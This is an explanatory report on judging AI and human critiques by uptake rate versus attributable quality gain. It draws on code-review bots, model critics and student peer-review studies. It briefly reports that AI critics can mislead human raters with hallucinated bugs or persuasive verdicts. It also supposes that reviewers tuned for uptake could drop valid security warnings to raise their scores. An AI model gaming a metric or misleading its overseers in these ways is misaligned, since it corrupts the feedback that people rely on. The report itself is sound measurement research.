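# Uptake rate and quality gain as measures of how useful a critique is

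## What uptake rate and quality gain each measure

A critique is a set of written comments on what is wrong with a draft, an answer or a piece of code, or what could be better. The critic is the person or model that writes the comments, and the reviser is the person or model that receives them and changes the work. A critique's usefulness can be scored by its uptake rate, which is the share of its comments the reviser acted on, or by its quality gain, which is how much the work's grade improved after revision. The two scores are related, because a reviser who ignores every comment gets nothing out of them, but they can rank the same two critics in opposite orders.

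Suppose a student gets an essay draft back with ten comments, most of them about commas, one about a paragraph with no evidence, and one about a conclusion that contradicts the opening. The student then revises the essay. The uptake rate is the share of comments the student acted on, and the quality gain is how much better the revision is than the draft. Measuring the gain takes more work because someone has to grade both versions, preferably without knowing which is which. Much research on AI-written feedback measures neither. According to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), which reports a trial in a large undergraduate course, most evaluations use only expert ratings or automated analysis of the comments themselves.

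In AI development, the critic is often a model, and the work is code or an answer that another model wrote. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reads a programming question and a model's answer, then writes comments attached to quoted parts of the code. OpenAI built it for the contractors who judge such answers, so its comments are meant to improve a person's verdict on the code. A later OpenAI reviewer comments on proposed changes to working software, and the code's authors revise the code in response. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports an uptake rate of 52.7% for this reviewer, meaning the share of its comments that the code's authors address with a code change.

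AI companies train models partly on human judgements of their outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that this feedback may become unreliable once models surpass the people supervising them, and lists AI critics among the proposed remedies. A critic doesn't solve this problem if people find it convincing but their judgements become no more accurate. If it repeatedly leads them into the same mistake, that mistake ends up in the training data. McAleese and colleagues wrote that an ideal evaluation would compare models trained with and without critique assistance for the human raters. They considered that too expensive and assumed that contractors who catch more bugs would produce better models, but acknowledged that this might not hold because critics may introduce consistent new biases.

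### Definitions

Call the draft y0. Call the work y1 after a revision with the critique, and y-none after a revision of the same draft without it. S is a quality score, such as an essay grade or the share of tests a program passes. Then:

- uptake rate = comments acted on / comments issued
- raw gain = S(y1) − S(y0)
- attributable gain = S(y1) − S(y-none)

The two gains differ by S(y-none) − S(y0), the improvement the reviser would have made without the critique. This can be most of the raw gain. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several set-ups of the same model on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt solved 56.8% of them. The model working alone, but retrying when a checker rejected its answer, solved 78.8%. A team of planner, solver and reviewer solved 85.2%. The team therefore beat the single attempt by 28.4 points but solo retries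 by only 6.4, and some of those 6.4 points may come from the planner or from the team's roughly eightfold use of tokens.

Studies of model revisers often report the raw gain. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) define gain as S(y1) − S(y0), but caution that a capable reviser may improve a response without following the critique. The idea of comparing with y-none is older. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared revisions that used a critique with revisions that did not.

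The same letters serve when a person is judging an answer: y-none is the verdict without help and S is its accuracy. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the facts in model-written sentences. An AI rater handled the sentences on which it was confident and people handled the rest. This arrangement reached 89.3% accuracy with unassisted people and 91.3% when those people saw search results and evidence that an AI assistant had gathered. The attributable gain of the assistance is 2 points. (Search results are not a critique, but the subtraction is the same.)

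Uptake depends on what counts as a critique being "acted on". An acceptance rate is based on what the reviser says or clicks, such as agreeing in a reply or applying a suggested edit. A resolution rate is based on whether someone judges that the flagged issue is gone from the finished work. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an invented example in which these differ. A function should reject any quantity of zero or below, and a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. Someone reformats the code, and the review platform marks the comment "outdated" although the fault remains. The next version rejects negative numbers but accepts zero. The version after that is correct, but a later change to a helper function lets zero through again. Counting outdated comments as resolved would record a success at the reformatting, and rerunning the reviewer's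 own example would record one a version later. Both are too early, because the function still accepts zero.

Some definitions count a critique as useful if it is acted on, whether or not the work improves. *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software* (2026) reports that a 2015 study at Microsoft treated a review comment as useful if it led to a code change within one to ten lines of it, a rule that three later datasets adopted or adapted. The denominator of the uptake rate also varies. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), which studies feedback to trainee teachers, divides the number of suggestions the trainees implemented by the number of errors the feedback provider had recognised, so its uptake figures are not directly comparable with rates based on all comments issued.

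### Two critics and one draft

Suppose a reviser working alone improves a draft by 1.1 points. Six small fixes add 0.1 each, and other edits add the remaining 0.5.

Critic A makes ten comments. The reviser accepts eight, each worth 0.1, but six of the eight are small fixes the reviser would have made anyway. The work gains 0.8 from the accepted comments and 0.5 from the reviser's other edits, for a raw gain of 1.3. Subtracting the 1.1 that the reviser would have achieved alone leaves an attributable gain of 0.2, the value of the two new fixes.

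Critic B also issues ten comments, and the reviser accepts three. Two are right and add 1 point each, and one is wrong and subtracts 0.5, so the attributable gain is 1.5. The reviser still makes the six small fixes and the other edits, which add another 1.1, so the raw gain is 2.6.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments issued | 10 | 10 |
| Comments accepted | 8 | 3 |
| Uptake rate | 80% | 30% |
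| Raw gain | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 1.5 + 1.1 = 2.6 |
| Attributable gain | 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2 | 2.6 − 1.1 = 1.5 |

A has much higher uptake than B, but B has the higher gain of both kinds. Raw gain still makes A look much better than it is, because it includes the 1.1 that this draft would gain even if the critic made no comments. A's raw gain is half of B's (1.3 against 2.6), but after subtracting 1.1 from each, A's gain is less than a seventh of B's (0.2 against 1.5). The example assumes that the effects of edits add up and that reading comments does not crowd out the reviser's own ideas, and real revisions will often break both assumptions.

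### Four ways the measures separate

Trivial comments can raise the uptake rate with little gain in quality. Critic A's two new fixes each improve the work by only a tenth of a point, but each counts as much in the uptake rate as one of B's 1-point comments. A critic trained for uptake can therefore easily score high by writing small comments that nobody has a reason to refuse. Kim and colleagues make the same point about models as revisers, noting that feedback can be easy to follow and still lead only to superficial edits. More revision doesn't guarantee better work either. In a writing study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who got AI feedback from an "objective" persona added an average of 14.65 words to their drafts, compared with 6.69 for people who got it from a mildly sycophantic one. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the study found no significant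 difference in final writing quality, though its estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small one.

Six of the fixes counted in A's uptake rate would have happened anyway, and without them the rate drops from 80% to 20%. Those six can't be identified from a log of accepted comments, because a reviser who accepts a comment on a typo they had already spotted leaves the same record as one who had missed it. Only y-none shows the difference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a randomised study of peer reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR, found that reviews grew longer over the review period in every group, including the reviewers who had not been selected for feedback. Length is a poor stand-in for quality, but anyone who only compared reviews before and after feedback would have attributed all of that growth to the feedback.

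When the reviser accepts a wrong comment, uptake rate rises and quality gain falls. Accepting B's bad comment raised B's uptake rate from 20% to 30% and lowered its attributable gain from 2.0 to 1.5.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, followed this in a pilot on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. One model solved each problem, a reviewer accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique, and on a rejection the solver revised once. When the solver's own model acted as reviewer, it rejected 18 of the 52 answers that were correct. The solver changed its answer in three of those cases, and all three became wrong. In the other fifteen it returned the same correct answer. Accuracy with this reviewer was 58%, against 52% for the first attempts, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Had the solver given up all 18 correct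 answers, accuracy would have been 43%. The low uptake of bad critiques was protecting the result, and anyone who "improved" uptake across the board would have made the system worse. (Tanveer's gains are raw ones, because the condition without a reviewer keeps the first answer and allows no second try.)

People can make the same mistake. McAleese and colleagues noted that a critic's hallucinated bugs could lead contractors to make errors they might otherwise have avoided. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on the assistant when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, and that their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Counting acceptances would have favoured the first display because it was more persuasive.

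The remaining case is good comments that the reviser does not act on. The reviser did not act on seven of B's ten comments, and neither the uptake rate nor the gain shows whether those seven were right. If all of them were wrong, the reviser did well to leave them alone. But if two were right and worth 1 point each, a reviser who also acted on those two would have ended with an attributable gain of 3.5 from the same critique.

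This happens often in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. In their team with a dedicated reviewer, 86.1% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64.4% when three peers discussed a shared answer. Yet a useful critique changed the reviewed team's next answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% among the peers, who also solved more problems overall (89.2% to 85.2%). Here, the team with higher uptake got better final results even though its warnings were less accurate. Making the solver acknowledge each critique in words lowered final accuracy, which is a reason to be wary of acceptance rates based on a reviser's polite reply.

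Human revisers sometimes have good reasons to reject a valid comment. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 17,500 comments from the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that developers had rejected. In 23.7% of cases, the developers had deliberately chosen the design trade-off, and in 18.3%, the suggestion went against their personal coding preferences. Such comments can be technically correct and still be of little use to that developer.

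Uptake and gain thus both measure a critic paired with a particular reviser. Kim and colleagues tested this on writing tasks by varying the reviser and the critic separately. When the draft and critique were fixed, larger revisers followed the critique more closely (higher adherence) and gained substantially more from it. Larger critics, tested with a fixed draft and reviser, wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but on average this did little to increase adherence or gain. Comparing two critics therefore requires giving them the same revisers, or at least similar ones.

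### The reader's time

Both critics in the example cost the reviser ten comments' worth of reading, and neither measure includes that cost. Trębacz and colleagues do include it when they decide what their code reviewer should report. They want findings that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where C_saved is the benefit of catching a real problem, and the other two terms are the cost of checking the finding and the expected damage from a false alarm. A correct comment can come out negative on this formula. Their example is a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

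The same reasoning applies to A and B. Let t be the value of the time needed to read and check one comment, in the same points as S. Ten comments take 10t, so A is worth having only if t is below 0.02, while B is worth having up to 0.15. At t = 0.05, A's net value is −0.3 and B's is +1.0. The weakness of this calculation is that somebody has to choose the exchange rate between minutes and quality points. The attributable gain reflects none of the time spent on comments unless the reviser has a deadline. In that case it reflects part of it, because the reviser has less time for the edits that went into y-none.

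AI feedback can make code review harder or slower. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists too many AI comments, and comments that are too verbose or complex, among the challenges of AI code review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that comments on trivial style issues distract from critical flaws and delay the acceptance of finished code. At Meta, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), code reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written patches responding to their comments. After Meta collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view, the slowdown went away and the job of fixing the code returned to the people who wrote it.

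## Acceptance and resolution counts from AI code reviewers in use

Most published uptake rates for AI critics come from code review. A developer proposes a change to a codebase as a pull request, reviewers attach comments to particular lines, and the developer revises the code until someone merges it. Platforms such as GitHub keep the comments, the replies and every version of the code, so a company can compute an uptake rate from existing records without recruiting participants or grading the work.

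### How the counts are produced

One kind of acceptance rate comes from developers' replies. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, researchers downloaded CodeRabbit's comments and the replies to them from GitHub, and GPT-5.1 sorted the replies into three classes. "Fixed in new commit" counts as acceptance, and so does opening a ticket to deal with the problem later. A reply counts as discussion if it calls in another person by username. The prompt assigns everything else to rejection, so an unclear reply lowers the acceptance rate. The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on 297 comments and got a kappa of 0.74, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. (They describe that sample as 10% of the dataset, but it is about 1%.)

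Some tools write an edit that the developer can apply with a button, and the platform's log of those clicks gives another acceptance rate. According to a figure that Alenezi cites, code authors at Google addressed 7.5% of all reviewer comments by applying an edit that a model had suggested. This figure excludes problems that developers fixed by hand.

Some companies make developers label review comments, so researchers can count the labels. At the appliance maker Beko, developers must give every comment a final status, such as "fixed" or "wontFix", before they can merge.

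Measuring a resolution rate requires checking the finished code, and a model now usually does this. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and a reviewer called Bugbot, has a model decide at merge time which of the reported bugs the author resolved. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Building a better Bugbot* that Cursor, while developing the measure, checked the model's verdicts with the people who wrote the code and found nearly all of them correct. A prompt in *CodeReviewBench* (2026) instructs such a judge to look for a change in the same file or a closely related area, together with either an acknowledgement from the developer or an edit that precisely implements the suggestion, and not to count coincidental changes. This judging takes one or two model calls per comment.

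Checking only whether the code near the comment changed takes even less work. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* says that earlier resolution rates from Atlassian, in Goldman, Lin and colleagues' *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (2025), relied on this kind of check. Alenezi tested a related shortcut, which treats a comment as resolved once its line is outdated, on 441 synthetic review concerns. When the problem remained, the shortcut marked it as resolved 72.9% of the time. This shows that the shortcut can fail badly, but it doesn't estimate the error rate on GitHub, because Alenezi built the test cases to include partial repairs and relapses.

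The methods can score the same behaviour differently:

| What the developer does | Reply | Click | Required label | Judge at merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the problem by hand, writes nothing | missing from the data | not applied | fixed | resolved |
| Agrees and opens a ticket for later | accepted | not applied | not fixed | unresolved |
| Changes nothing, writes nothing | missing from the data | not applied | wontFix | unresolved |

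*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) classifies how developers respond to comments from AI agents. It has separate categories for developers who act on a suggestion without marking the comment as resolved, those who agree but postpone the work, and those who hand the work to a colleague or back to an agent.

### The rates that studies report

The CodeRabbit study covers 31,073 comments in 239 public repositories. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. They accepted comments about whether the code works (36.5%) at nearly the same rate as comments about how easy it will be to maintain (35.8%). The reasons for rejection differed more. Developers dismissed 35.1% of the comments about function as invalid, compared with 25.1% of those about maintenance, where they more often agreed that the point was sound but preferred their own way. Two critics with the same uptake rate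 can therefore have different faults.

These breakdowns rely on a model to sort the comments by type. In the CodeRabbit study, the model's labels agreed well with the researchers' (kappa 0.78). Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, which describes a similar sorting by GPT-4.1, reports only moderate agreement with human labels. If the sorting errors are random, they make the types look more alike than they are.

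Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 16 AI reviewers that run as GitHub Actions, add-ons that start when someone opens or updates a pull request. They collected 22,326 comments from 178 repositories that had installed one of these reviewers and had at least 50 pull requests. They tested only 4,486 AI comments for uptake, all from four tools, after dropping comments on unmerged pull requests, comments in languages other than English (mostly Korean) and several smaller groups. For comparison, they added 1,166 comments by human reviewers in the same repositories over the same periods.

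One model then checked whether each comment contained a specific, actionable suggestion. A second compared the reviewed version of the file with the merged version to determine whether the developer had carried out at least part of the suggestion. On 150 human-labelled comments, the two models together distinguished addressed comments from the rest with an average accuracy of 91.5%.

| Reviewer | Comments tested | Addressed, of all comments | Addressed, of specific suggestions |
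|---|---|---|---|
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (CodeRabbit) | 713 | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| Human reviewers | 1,166 | 60.0% | 79% |

For 87% of the comments from the first two tools, the file never changed again before the merge, compared with 8% of human comments. Most of the AI comments had no later change to judge, so a strict judge can't explain the low rates. The AI comments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, though, so the rates are weak evidence of how reviewers built on current models perform.

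Sun and colleagues also looked at pull requests that developers closed without merging. ChatGPT-CodeReview's rate in these was 3.0% (17 of 570 comments), not far below its 4.2% in merged requests. Two other tools had rates of zero, but they had made only 14 and 18 comments, and the fourth tool had made none. Leaving out closed requests probably overstates the tools' rates slightly.

OpenAI's 52.7% is much higher, though Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often helped authors make the changes. Trębacz and colleagues also split the rate by who wrote the code. Authors made a change after 46% of the comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of those on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a change addressed a comment. Over 80% of the reactions that users left on comments were positive, so the tool looks considerably better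 when judged by reactions than by changes to the code. Reacting is optional, though, and those who react may not be typical.

### The denominator

CodeRabbit's 36.4% is a share of only the comments that developers replied to, which were 9% of the 332,693 the study started from. If developers acted on none of the other 301,620, the acceptance rate over all comments would be 3.4%, and if they acted on every one, it would be 94.1%. The true rate is surely well inside that range, but the replies can't narrow it, because developers have no reason to write back when they fix a typo or when they have stopped reading the bot's comments.

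The choice of repositories adds to the problem. The researchers kept only projects in which more than 20 pull requests mentioned CodeRabbit's account directly, to exclude teams that had only tried the tool briefly. The remaining teams habitually talk to the bot, so they may be more receptive to it than most teams, or may just argue with it more.

In Sun and colleagues' results, the ranking of two tools depends on the denominator. ai-codereviewer ranks above ChatGPT-CodeReview when the denominator is all comments (6.5% against 4.2%), but the two tie at 7.1% when it is specific suggestions, because ChatGPT-CodeReview wrote many more comments that only summarised the code or gave vague advice. Excluding those comments is reasonable for someone who wants to know how developers treat concrete suggestions, but a developer who has to read every comment would want them counted. The paper's discussion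 obscures the denominator by describing 19.2% and 60% as shares of valid comments, when both are shares of all comments.

In Meta's trial of AI-written fixes for reviewers' comments, the uptake rate was 10.5% or 21.2%, depending on what one counts. Reviews took longer while reviewers could see the fixes, but neither figure reflects this because the rate doesn't include clicks by the people who were slowed down.

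There are also two figures for Beko. Alenezi cites a report that developers resolved 73.8% of the automated comments in a deployment there. In a later study, *Understanding the Limits of Automated Evaluation for Code Review Bots in Practice*, Karakaya, Torun and colleagues (2026) removed comments with the statuses "active", "pending" and "closed", and 66.6% of the remaining 2,604 were labelled "fixed". "Closed" meant that the developer had not implemented the comment for some outside reason. Whether closed comments belong in the denominator depends on whether the rate is meant to describe the comments or what happened to the code.

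### Is an unresolved comment a false alarm?

Zhao writes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that when Bugbot launched in July 2025, developers resolved 52% of the bugs it reported, "indicating the rest were false positives". If that inference were sound, the resolution rate would directly measure the reviewer's accuracy.

The CodeRabbit study is a good test of whether rejected comments are false alarms, because it sorted rejections by reason. False positives made up 43.3% of them, and valid comments that conflicted with a deliberate trade-off or a personal preference made up another 42.0%. The rest were redundant or out of scope. Bugbot looks for bugs and not for style problems, so CodeRabbit's comments on functional defects are the fairer comparison. Developers rejected 56.5% of those comments, 35.8% as invalid in some way and 20.7% as valid but unwanted. They therefore considered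 more than a third of the rejected comments on functional defects valid.

Developers who leave a comment unaddressed may also intend to come back to it. Sun and colleagues found 50 replies to AI comments that had not led to a change. In 64% of them the developer defended the existing code, in 14% the comment started a technical debate, and in 10% the developer meant to follow the suggestion later. The sample is small, but it shows that "unresolved" covers several situations.

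A resolved comment is not necessarily correct either. A merge-time judge checks only whether the developer dealt with the issue that the comment described, so it records a success even if the developer carries out a wrong suggestion.

Zhao then ranks six products by resolution rate on public repositories. Bugbot comes first with 78.13%, followed by Greptile (63.49%), CodeRabbit (48.96%), GitHub Copilot (46.69%), Codex (45.07%) and Gemini Code Assist (30.93%). The samples are large, from 11,419 to 50,310 pull requests per product, but the main difficulty remains that different teams chose different products.

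Teams and developers vary widely in how they treat comments. Across the four tools that Sun and colleagues tested, contributors with at most 30 earlier commits in the project addressed 16.1% of the AI reviewers' specific suggestions, while those with more than about 1,000 addressed 3.3%. Developers were also more likely to act on comments from ChatGPT-CodeReview if the project had set it to run only on request (12.8% against 6.8%). Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) claims that acceptance depends on the team and that switching the reviewing model barely matters. Kodus is a vendor too, although this claim contradicts the usual sales pitch. Its comparison is also uneven, with 44,324 data points for Gemini and between 358 and 980 for each of the other models.

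Cursor also invented the measure, tuned Bugbot to it through 40 major experiments, and scored its rivals with its own judge. Zhao doesn't report whether anyone checked that judge on the rivals' comments, or the number of comments per pull request. Bugbot may still be the best of the six. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign the products to pull requests within the same teams.

### When models and developers disagree

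If developers' decisions are a noisy measure of a comment's usefulness, a company might ask a model to judge the comment directly. Karakaya and colleagues tried this on the 2,604 comments from Beko, of which developers had marked 1,733 "fixed" and 871 "wontFix". Three models judged whether each comment was useful, given the pull request's title, description and code changes. The researchers tested each model with two prompting methods and two scales, for a total of twelve combinations.

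Agreement with the developers' labels ranged from 0.44 to 0.62. A judge that called every comment useful would have reached 0.67, higher than any of the twelve. For the prompting method that scored best, a correlation that corrects for the uneven split between the labels ranged from −0.06 to 0.01 across the three models, so their verdicts carried essentially no information about what the developers had decided.

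Karakaya and colleagues attribute much of this to the labels. They interviewed a director of software engineering at Beko, who said that developers may choose "wontFix" very quickly because the priority is often to get the change into production. This explanation is plausible, but it is one manager's account and doesn't show how many labels are wrong. The researchers are less careful in their introduction, where they cite earlier work at Beko for the statement that 33.4% of bot comments can be incorrect, misleading or inapplicable. That is also the share of "wontFix" labels in the dataset.

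There is as much reason to doubt the judges. Switching GPT-5.2 from a yes-or-no question to a five-point scale raised its agreement from 0.44 to 0.58, although the labels stayed the same. That increase may not mean better judgement, because any score above zero counted as "useful", even one for minor or generic advice, and this pushed verdicts towards the more common label. The judges were also given very little context. The director pointed out that developers consider how the system behaves when it runs and what safeguards exist elsewhere in the code, neither of which is visible in the changed lines.

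A third possibility is that neither side is wrong. The models rated whether a comment was correct, clear and worth acting on, whereas the developers decided whether to act on it before this merge. Developers could properly decline a valid comment on a prototype that the team will throw away next week, even if the models had properly rated it highly.

Low agreement fits all three explanations. To choose between them, someone with full knowledge of the code and no deadline would have to re-examine the disputed comments. DoorDash did something similar while building a benchmark for AI reviewers. It asked the engineers who had written the pull requests to label possible findings, then compared their labels with the original findings and an AI agent's verdicts. It found the human feedback "valuable but frequently wrong", because engineers missed valid issues and also accepted weak claims, even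 though they were labelling for a benchmark and not hurrying to merge.

This is consistent with the high accuracy reported by Cursor and by Sun and colleagues for their judges, because a model can reliably detect whether a comment was resolved and still be poor at judging whether it was useful. The judges in those two reports see the later code and decide whether the developer dealt with the issue, largely by comparing two versions of a file. The judges in the Beko study had to predict a comment's worth without seeing what happened after it was made.

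### The case for counting

Counting the comments that lead to code changes gives better evidence of usefulness than counting thumbs-ups, because a developer who changes code spends time on it and takes responsibility for the result. Goldman, Lin and colleagues argue that when developers routinely resolve a tool's comments with code changes, the comments fit their needs and their way of working.

The count can also give a reviewer credit for new findings. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on a set of known bugs and acknowledged that, because the set contained only issues people had already identified, it couldn't show whether a new finding was right. In deployment, the code's author sees the new finding and decides what to do about it.

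Acceptance data is also current. The CodeRabbit researchers tracked acceptance month by month and found that it rose by about half a percentage point per month over two years, which they credit to improvements in the tool. A change in the mix of users could produce the same trend. Kodus reports that two trends in its own data, in pull request size and time to merge, disappeared when it followed a fixed set of teams.

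Uptake tends to fall when a tool produces noise. ChatGPT-CodeReview sends the model a short, generic prompt, and 40% of its comments contained no specific suggestion. CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer uses a prompt of more than 400 words that includes an instruction to avoid generalities, and 23% of its comments contained no specific suggestion. Developers addressed 4.2% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments and 19.2% of ai-pr-reviewer's. The pattern doesn't always hold, since code-review-gpt had the lowest uptake of all although only 20% of its comments lacked a specific suggestion.

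A very low rate is more informative than a high one. If developers act on 0.9% of a tool's comments, the comments can hardly be improving the code, however good they are, and people still spend time reading them. A rate of 80% doesn't show whether the changes were worth making or would have happened anyway.

### When the count becomes the target

A company can try to raise its resolution rate by not posting comments that developers are likely to ignore. Atlassian built a comment ranker to do this, explaining that unfiltered comments from a language model can be noisy, nit-picky or factually wrong. The company also reports that pull requests resolved by its review agent had a 30% shorter cycle time than those resolved by people. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranker or the agent, because the agent may have handled easier pull requests.

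Researchers in the CodeRabbit study trained small models to predict whether a developer would reject a comment, given the comment and the code. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.76. If the test comments had the same mix as the whole dataset, with 56.3% rejected, a filter that flagged every comment would score 0.72.

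Out of 100 comments with that mix, developers would reject 56 and accept or discuss the other 44. The best filter would remove 72 of the 100, including 49 that developers would have rejected and 23 that they would have accepted or discussed. Developers would accept or discuss about 21 of the remaining 28. Judged by the rate alone, the filter looks very successful, because the share of comments that developers accept or discuss rises from 44% to 74%, but the number of such comments falls by more than half, from 44 to about 21.

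Whether the trade is worth it depends on what the lost comments contained and how much the developers' time is worth. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that they made a similar trade, giving up some recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer finds) for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. An uptake rate reflects the benefit of that decision but not the loss, since a bug the reviewer didn't report is in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

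Cursor's published record is better than this on one point, since it gives the number of bugs flagged as well as the resolution rate. Kaplan reports that over 40 experiments the resolution rate rose from 52% to over 70%, while the number of bugs flagged per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Resolved bugs per pull request therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and unresolved ones stayed at about 0.2, so Bugbot didn't reach its higher rate by flagging fewer bugs. Cursor also tested changes on code in which people had marked the bugs, and it filters out compiler warnings and documentation errors, which would otherwise be an easy source of comments that nobody refuses.

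Bugbot's learned rules tailor its reviews to individual teams. It turns downvotes and replies into candidate rules, tests them on incoming pull requests, promotes those that do well and disables those that consistently draw negative signals. It also learns from issues that human reviewers raised and it missed, which should lead it to find more issues, not only make fewer comments. Zhao reports more than 44,000 such rules in more than 110,000 repositories. He gives no resolution rate with and without the rules, and he attributes Bugbot's improvement up to that point entirely to offline experiments, so the rise to nearly 80% is not evidence that the rules work.

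A team that habitually dismisses valid warnings, such as those about security, could teach its AI reviewer to stop giving them. The resolution rate would then rise as the code got worse. Nothing Cursor or Atlassian has published shows this happening or rules it out. A reviewer tuned for uptake might also drift towards bugs that are easy to fix. Sun and colleagues found that developers addressed 23.2% of the AI suggestions that consisted mostly of code, but only 4.2% of those with no code, perhaps because developers can paste code straight in. This is an association, and the comments with code may also have been better, but a reviewer tuned for uptake would learn to write them either way. Cursor has since launched a feature that starts an agent to fix the bugs Bugbot finds, which makes it even easier to accept a comment without much thought.

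Evidence about the code after the merge would tell us more about whether the comments are useful than a further rise in the uptake rate. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes. That is the right outcome to measure, but they give no figures or comparison group. A company could make the comparison from its existing records if it withheld a random share of its AI reviewer's comments.

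## Schemes for coding what a reviser did with each comment

When usage logs don't show whether a critique improved the work, raters can learn more by comparing the draft with the revision, comment by comment. They use a revision coding scheme, a set of written rules for labelling what the reviser changed in response to a comment and whether the change helped. Most of these schemes come from research on student writing, where researchers often have every draft and comment.

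### One paragraph and three comments

Suppose a student's essay contains this paragraph:

> School should start later. Teenagers need more sleep than adults. In one survey, most students said they was tired in class. Buses would also be cheaper.

A classmate leaves three comments:

1. "Clear opening claim, but how much later?"
2. "Who answered the survey? Also, 'they was' should be 'they were'."
3. "Nothing supports the sentence about buses. Back it up or cut it."

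The student then revises the paragraph:

> School should start later. Teenagers need more sleep than adults, so early classes hurt their learning. In a survey of 40 students at this school, most said they were tired in class. Buses would also be cheaper because everyone likes a later start.

A rater first splits the comments into single points. The first comment contains praise and a question, and the second contains a question and a correction, so the three comments become five points. The rater drops the praise because it doesn't ask for a change, and would also drop a comment that only summarised the paragraph. For each of the four remaining points, the rater looks for an edit that could answer it, decides whether the student implemented the point, and judges how the edit affected the quality of the work.

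| Point | Matching edit | Implemented? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the opening claim | (dropped) | | |
| Say how much later | none in this paragraph | no | |
| Say who answered the survey | "40 students at this school" | yes | better |
| Correct "they was" | "they were" | yes | better |
| Support the bus sentence or cut it | "because everyone likes a later start" | yes | no different |

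The uptake rate is three out of four, or 75%, but only two of the four points led to an improvement. If the rater had kept the praise in the denominator, the uptake rate would be 60%.

Raters could easily give the bus sentence other labels. The student tried to support it, so a rater looking for a related change would mark the point as implemented. A rater checking whether the problem is gone would not mark it that way, because the popularity of a later start is not evidence that buses would be cheaper. Some raters would also say the edit made the paragraph worse, since it added a bad argument where there was none. A scheme needs rules for such cases before coding starts, or raters will settle them differently.

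### Comments and revisers that drop out of the count

Nelson and Schunn (2008), in *The nature of feedback*, applied a similar procedure to 24 essays from an undergraduate history course, but left out the last step, judging the effect. They split the classmates' reviews into 1,073 segments, each on a single topic. About 636 of these pointed out a problem or offered a solution, and the rest were praise or summary. In only 462 cases could the coders tell whether the student had implemented the point. They skipped segments about whether the essay showed insight beyond the course material, because they hadn't attended the course. They also skipped 18 others that were too vague.

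Students implemented about 54% of those 462 segments. The rate for all 636 could be from 39% to 67%, depending on what they did with the other 174.

Wu and Schunn (2021), in *From plans to actions*, coded the comments that 125 American high-school students received from classmates on an essay. They dropped 9% of the 2,466 comments that asked for a change, because they were too vague to trace. Dropping them makes sense in a study of how students revise, but in a comparison of critics it would favour those who write vaguely.

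Leaving out revisers who changed nothing has a larger effect. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, a model judged which pieces of feedback the ICLR reviewers had incorporated into their reviews. Reviewers who updated their reviews incorporated an average of 69.3% of the feedback, but only about 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. If the others received a similar number of items and acted on none, including them lowers the average to about 18%.

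The trainee teachers in *AI, Expert or Peer?* revised a mathematics learning goal that contained three known mistakes. Each of the 273 trainees received one of 30 feedback messages, written by ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow trainee. The uptake index, or suggestions implemented per mistake recognised, was 52% for ChatGPT (103 of 198), 45% for experts (96 of 211) and 42% for fellow trainees (44 of 106). The researchers excluded 13 cases with missing or invalid data, counting an unchanged learning goal as invalid. Some of the excluded trainees may have ignored the feedback, so the exclusion probably raises the index a little.

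The index also hides most of the difference between ChatGPT and the fellow trainees. Fellow trainees' messages usually pointed out only one mistake. Trainees who received a ChatGPT message implemented 1.2 suggestions on average, compared with 0.5 for those who received a fellow trainee's message, even though the uptake rates are only 10 points apart.

In this design, the researchers knew what was wrong with the learning goal, so a trainee who implemented a suggestion about one of the three mistakes very likely improved the goal. With an ordinary essay, raters have to judge separately whether a change improved the text.

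### Where one edit ends and the next begins

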